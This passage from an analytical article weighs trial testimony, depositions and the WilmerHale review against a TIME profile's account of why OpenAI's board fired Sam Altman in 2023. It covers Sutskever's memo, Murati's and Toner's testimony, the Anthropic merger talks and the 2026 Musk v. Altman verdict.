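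Bensinger's reading fits the evidence better, since the directors never tried to make their case. Even so, a board that must persuade employees whose wealth depends on the company may be able to remove a chief executive for obvious misconduct but not for the gradual loss of trust that the profile describes.

The new board promised to strengthen OpenAI's governance and gave Microsoft a non-voting observer seat. Mowshowitz thought the promise could mean exactly what was needed or a rubber stamp. OpenAI later tried to change from a nonprofit to a for-profit structure. It gave up that plan in 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who could have blocked it, according to a Verge article reproduced by techyes. The nonprofit would instead keep overseeing the business, which would become a public benefit corporation. Fortune (2025) reported that the nonprofit's board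 still had complete control of OpenAI in June 2025.

The nonprofit kept control when the conversion took effect that October, so the principle Altman had promoted in 2023 survived. But investors' returns are no longer capped, so they have more to lose if a future board dismisses a successful chief executive. Altman also has a seat on the board again.

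## What later evidence shows about the profile's claims

Three of the four directors who fired Altman have since described their reasons under oath, and so has Murati, whom they chose to replace him. Their testimony comes from a 2024 lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk claimed that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves, and wanted the court to remove both from their posts. During the trial, held in Oakland from 27 April to 18 May 2026, Musk's lawyers therefore spent days on whether Altman's colleagues could trust him.

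Unlike Bajekal and Perrigo's anonymous sources, these witnesses gave their names, faced questions from the other side and risked prosecution if they lied. They still had their own interests. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies since leaving OpenAI, but Sutskever also held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so he could lose money by damaging the company.

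### Who complained about Altman

The profile said that senior leaders had taken concerns about Altman to the directors, but gave no details. The testimony strongly supports this claim. In a video deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley said the board had "buckets of concerns", including lies, resistance to oversight and reports from senior leaders. She said the directors were hearing about a "toxic culture" in which other people copied Altman's dishonesty.

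Sutskever was one of those leaders as well as a director. According to Newsday (2026), Toner testified that the process began when he confided his concerns to her. In an October 2025 deposition, published online as *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever said that after he had talked to the independent directors, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. He responded with a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of turning his executives against one another. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He also wrote a similar memo about Brockman, so higher page counts for "the Sutskever memos" may include both.

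Sutskever sent the Altman memo only to the three independent directors. He said that if Altman had learned of their discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Bajekal and Perrigo's sources had given much the same reason for the board's secrecy.

Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. In a September 2022 memo quoted by The Standard, more than a year before the firing, she told Altman that "constant panic" around projects and people "generates chaos and churn". She answered "Not always", after a long pause, when a lawyer asked whether she had thought Altman was honest by the autumn of 2023.

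Murati's testimony also supports the profile's account of Altman feigning agreement. She said he would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Two people had told Bajekal and Perrigo that Altman repeatedly received feedback about his dishonesty. Murati's 2022 memo is weaker support for that claim, because the lines quoted from it concern disorder and haste.

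Yet Murati wanted Altman to remain chief executive. She pressed the directors for a fuller justification after they fired him, and testified that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". This helps explain why OpenAI's leaders complained about Altman and then asked for him back. It also shows that signing the staff letter revealed little about a person's opinion of him. Murati, who signed first, had supplied most of the evidence against him, and Sutskever, who had compiled it, signed too. Their accounts do not fully agree, however. Sutskever testified that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

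### How long Sutskever had wanted Altman out

Sutskever testified in his deposition that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, but for most of that time it did not seem feasible. He said he was waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", and departures from the board in 2023 produced that majority.

This supports the claim by Bajekal and Perrigo's sources that the quarrel over Toner's paper did not prompt the firing, at least in Sutskever's case. It also weakens the theory that Sutskever turned against Altman because he lost responsibilities in October 2023. But one section of the memo did involve a personal dispute, accusing Altman of pitting another researcher, Jakub Pachocki, against Sutskever by telling the two men conflicting things about how the company would be run.

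### How much Sutskever had checked

OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy used the deposition to show that Sutskever had not checked much of his evidence. For instance, his memo said that Y Combinator, the startup investor Altman once ran, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever had heard this from Murati, who was passing on a conversation with Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. He never asked Lightcap about it or spoke to several other people the memo named as witnesses, and he said that doing so hadn't occurred to him.

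The memo suggested people for the directors to interview, but Sutskever did not know whether anyone had interviewed them. He told Eddy that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although he had not discovered any facts that changed his view.

The board's case therefore depended heavily on Murati. If she had misunderstood or exaggerated something, Sutskever would have repeated the error, and directors who read his memo could have mistaken it for independent confirmation. Her own testimony partly addresses this weakness, because she could describe firsthand what Altman had told her.

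Other complaints came from outside this circle. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. They had interviewed more than 100 people and read previously undisclosed memos, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* (2026). Dario Amodei, who left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic, wrote some of these memos. Farrow and Marantz wrote that his memos and Sutskever's amounted to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", as quoted in Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026).

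Amodei left OpenAI years before Sutskever wrote his memo, so he reached a similar view of Altman separately. But he is a rival, and he quarrelled with OpenAI's leaders while he worked there. According to Sutskever's memo, Amodei had wanted to run all of the company's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those demands were unfair and blamed Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting them.

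### What Altman told directors about Toner

The profile's most specific accusation was that Altman had falsely told one director that another, later identified as McCauley, wanted Toner off the board. Later evidence confirms that he discussed removing Toner but does not settle whether he made the false statement.

Sutskever testified that he found Toner's paper "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a board member. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at one point supported the idea. By then he had been thinking about Altman's removal for about a year. He did not remember the specifics of what he and Altman had said. He may have sincerely objected to the paper, or he may have been telling Altman what Altman wanted to hear.

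Toner made the accusation publicly in May 2024, when she said on the podcast The TED AI Show that Altman had lied to other directors to get her off the board. But she could not have heard those private conversations herself. McCauley knew what she herself had said about Toner, so she could contradict any false report of it. At the trial, the jury heard her say more generally that the directors "had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us".

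In his testimony, Altman blamed "misunderstandings", the same word he had used on X in 2023. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. He denied only the intent to deceive, so he could still have given a director a wrong idea of McCauley's opinion, for example by reading too much into a vague remark. The claim that he invented her support still depends mainly on Toner and on the people who spoke anonymously to reporters in 2023.

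### What the board did not know

Bajekal and Perrigo reported that Altman kept information flowing through himself, but they did not name anything he had withheld from the directors. Toner gave two examples in her May 2024 interview. She said that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, and that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies.

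Toner repeated the first example under oath in the deposition. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, as quoted by the Daily Journal. Zilis, who was also a director when ChatGPT came out, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI had released it "without any semblance of board communication". Zilis is not a neutral witness, because she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but her account agrees with that of Toner, who has no such connection to him.

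Altman may not have thought the launch important enough to tell the board about, since OpenAI introduced ChatGPT as a research preview and did not foresee how popular it would become. But Toner said that being left out made her believe Altman "was not motivated to help the board perform the oversight role", according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), who followed the trial live. In either case, the launch is the kind of example the profile lacked.

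Altman, who had presented himself as a chief executive with no financial stake in OpenAI, owned its startup fund on paper. This did not necessarily make him richer, but the board needed to know about it to judge whether he was independent. OpenAI removed his ownership in 2024.

Documents from the trial also showed that Altman had billions of dollars invested in companies that did business with OpenAI. He said that he generally recused himself where there might be a conflict. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, suggested that Altman had misled the US Senate in 2023 by testifying that he had no equity in OpenAI. Tech Brew reported that it now appears he did have some.

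Taylor, who became OpenAI's chairman after the firing, testified that Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest and had sent a note listing them before the board updated its policy. This is good evidence of how Altman dealt with the new board, but Taylor did not witness his dealings with the old one.

### The safety review

The profile contained little about safety, and the directors had said they were not firing Altman over the safety of OpenAI's products. Toner's 2024 interview made it less clear that the firing was separate from safety concerns. She said Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it impossible for directors to know how well those processes worked.

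Murati said Altman told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared one model to skip the internal board that reviewed new models before release. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Futurism's *Under Oath*.

Sutskever's memo appears to describe the same incident, under a heading about Altman lying to Murati. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, and Altman had allegedly misreported the opinion of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon. He did not know whether the model had gone through the review, and he admitted that he had only thought he knew whether Altman supported one. Murati is a better witness than Sutskever to what Altman said, because Altman said it to her, but Kwon would be the best person to confirm whether Altman had reported his opinion accurately.

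David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side hired as an expert, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. He was charging $1,500 an hour and had to assume the facts were as Molo presented them, but his reasoning does not depend on those facts. A board responsible for safety has to rely on its chief executive's reports about safety checks, whether or not it thinks any particular product is dangerous.

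The directors could therefore truthfully say that they had no dispute with Altman over safety and still worry about how his dishonesty would affect it. The profile made the firing seem to be about office politics and a disagreement over a board seat. Murati's account, if correct, is more serious, although it describes Altman misleading an executive, not the board.

### Whether his conduct justified the firing

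On 8 December 2023, two days after TIME published the profile, OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the firing. The lawyers interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of their findings but no full report.

WilmerHale found that the old board had "acted within its broad discretion" when it fired Altman, but that "his conduct did not mandate removal". The first finding is hard to reconcile with Conway's claim that Altman's offences were "not even close to fireable", but it is not a finding that the directors made the right choice.

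The review supports several of the profile's other claims. It found that the directors acted because they had lost trust in Altman, not over product safety, the pace of development or OpenAI's finances. It also found that they had not expected the firing to destabilise the company. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way".

WilmerHale concluded that the board's announcement of the firing, which said Altman was not consistently candid, had accurately given the directors' reasons. The summary of the firm's review does not state whether the directors were right about Altman. It mentions neither the attempt to remove Toner nor any other incident, and it attributes the firing to a "breakdown in trust" without stating who was to blame.

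The review criticized the directors for acting on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry, and without giving Altman an opportunity to respond to their concerns. Sutskever agreed that the process was "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. The directors' secrecy also made it harder to test Murati's evidence before they relied on it.

The new board unanimously backed Altman and Brockman, and Altman became a director again. Toner and McCauley responded in a joint statement, saying they had told the investigators that deception, manipulation and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable. Fortune (2024) reported that they later argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was the failure to tell the public what had really happened. Sutskever said he had no reason to doubt the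 independence of Taylor and Summers, the directors who oversaw the review.

### The talks with Anthropic

Sutskever also disclosed merger talks that the profile had not reported. Over the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He recalled that the other directors were much more supportive, Toner most of all, but that the talks ended quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

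The talks with Anthropic support the board's side in the dispute over who asked whom about Altman's return on 18 November. If the directors were considering handing OpenAI to Anthropic's leaders that weekend, they had not simply decided to invite Altman back.

They also support the suspicion that the directors favoured a rival, since Toner's paper had praised Anthropic only weeks earlier. Sutskever also confirmed the staff letter's claim that executives had been told OpenAI's destruction could be consistent with its mission. He said Toner had told them this, and he thought she had put it even more directly. But these events came after the vote, when the company was already in danger, so they are little evidence of why the directors had fired Altman.

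### Altman's defence and the verdict

Altman testified on 12 May. Molo began by asking whether he was completely trustworthy. "I think so," Altman replied after a pause, according to The Mendocino Voice. He later said he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson" and disagreed with the witnesses who had called him dishonest. Molo cited eight of them, including Musk.

Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, testified that he felt Altman had always been truthful with him, The Standard reported. His testimony is evidence against any claim that Altman lied to everyone. It is weaker evidence against Murati's statement that Altman told different people different things, because someone who was told the truth might never learn that a colleague was told something else.

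During the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers said that the case "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026). After less than two hours of deliberation, the jurors found that Musk had sued too late. A claim filed after the legal deadline fails even if the accusations behind it are true, so the jurors did not have to decide whom to believe, and their verdict did not determine whether Altman had been dishonest.

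A verdict on the merits might not have settled the matter either. The central question was whether Altman and Brockman had broken promises to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told The American Lawyer (2026) that only Musk had testified to any false promises. The jurors could have rejected Musk's account of 2017 and 2018 and still believed everything Murati, Toner and McCauley said about 2023.
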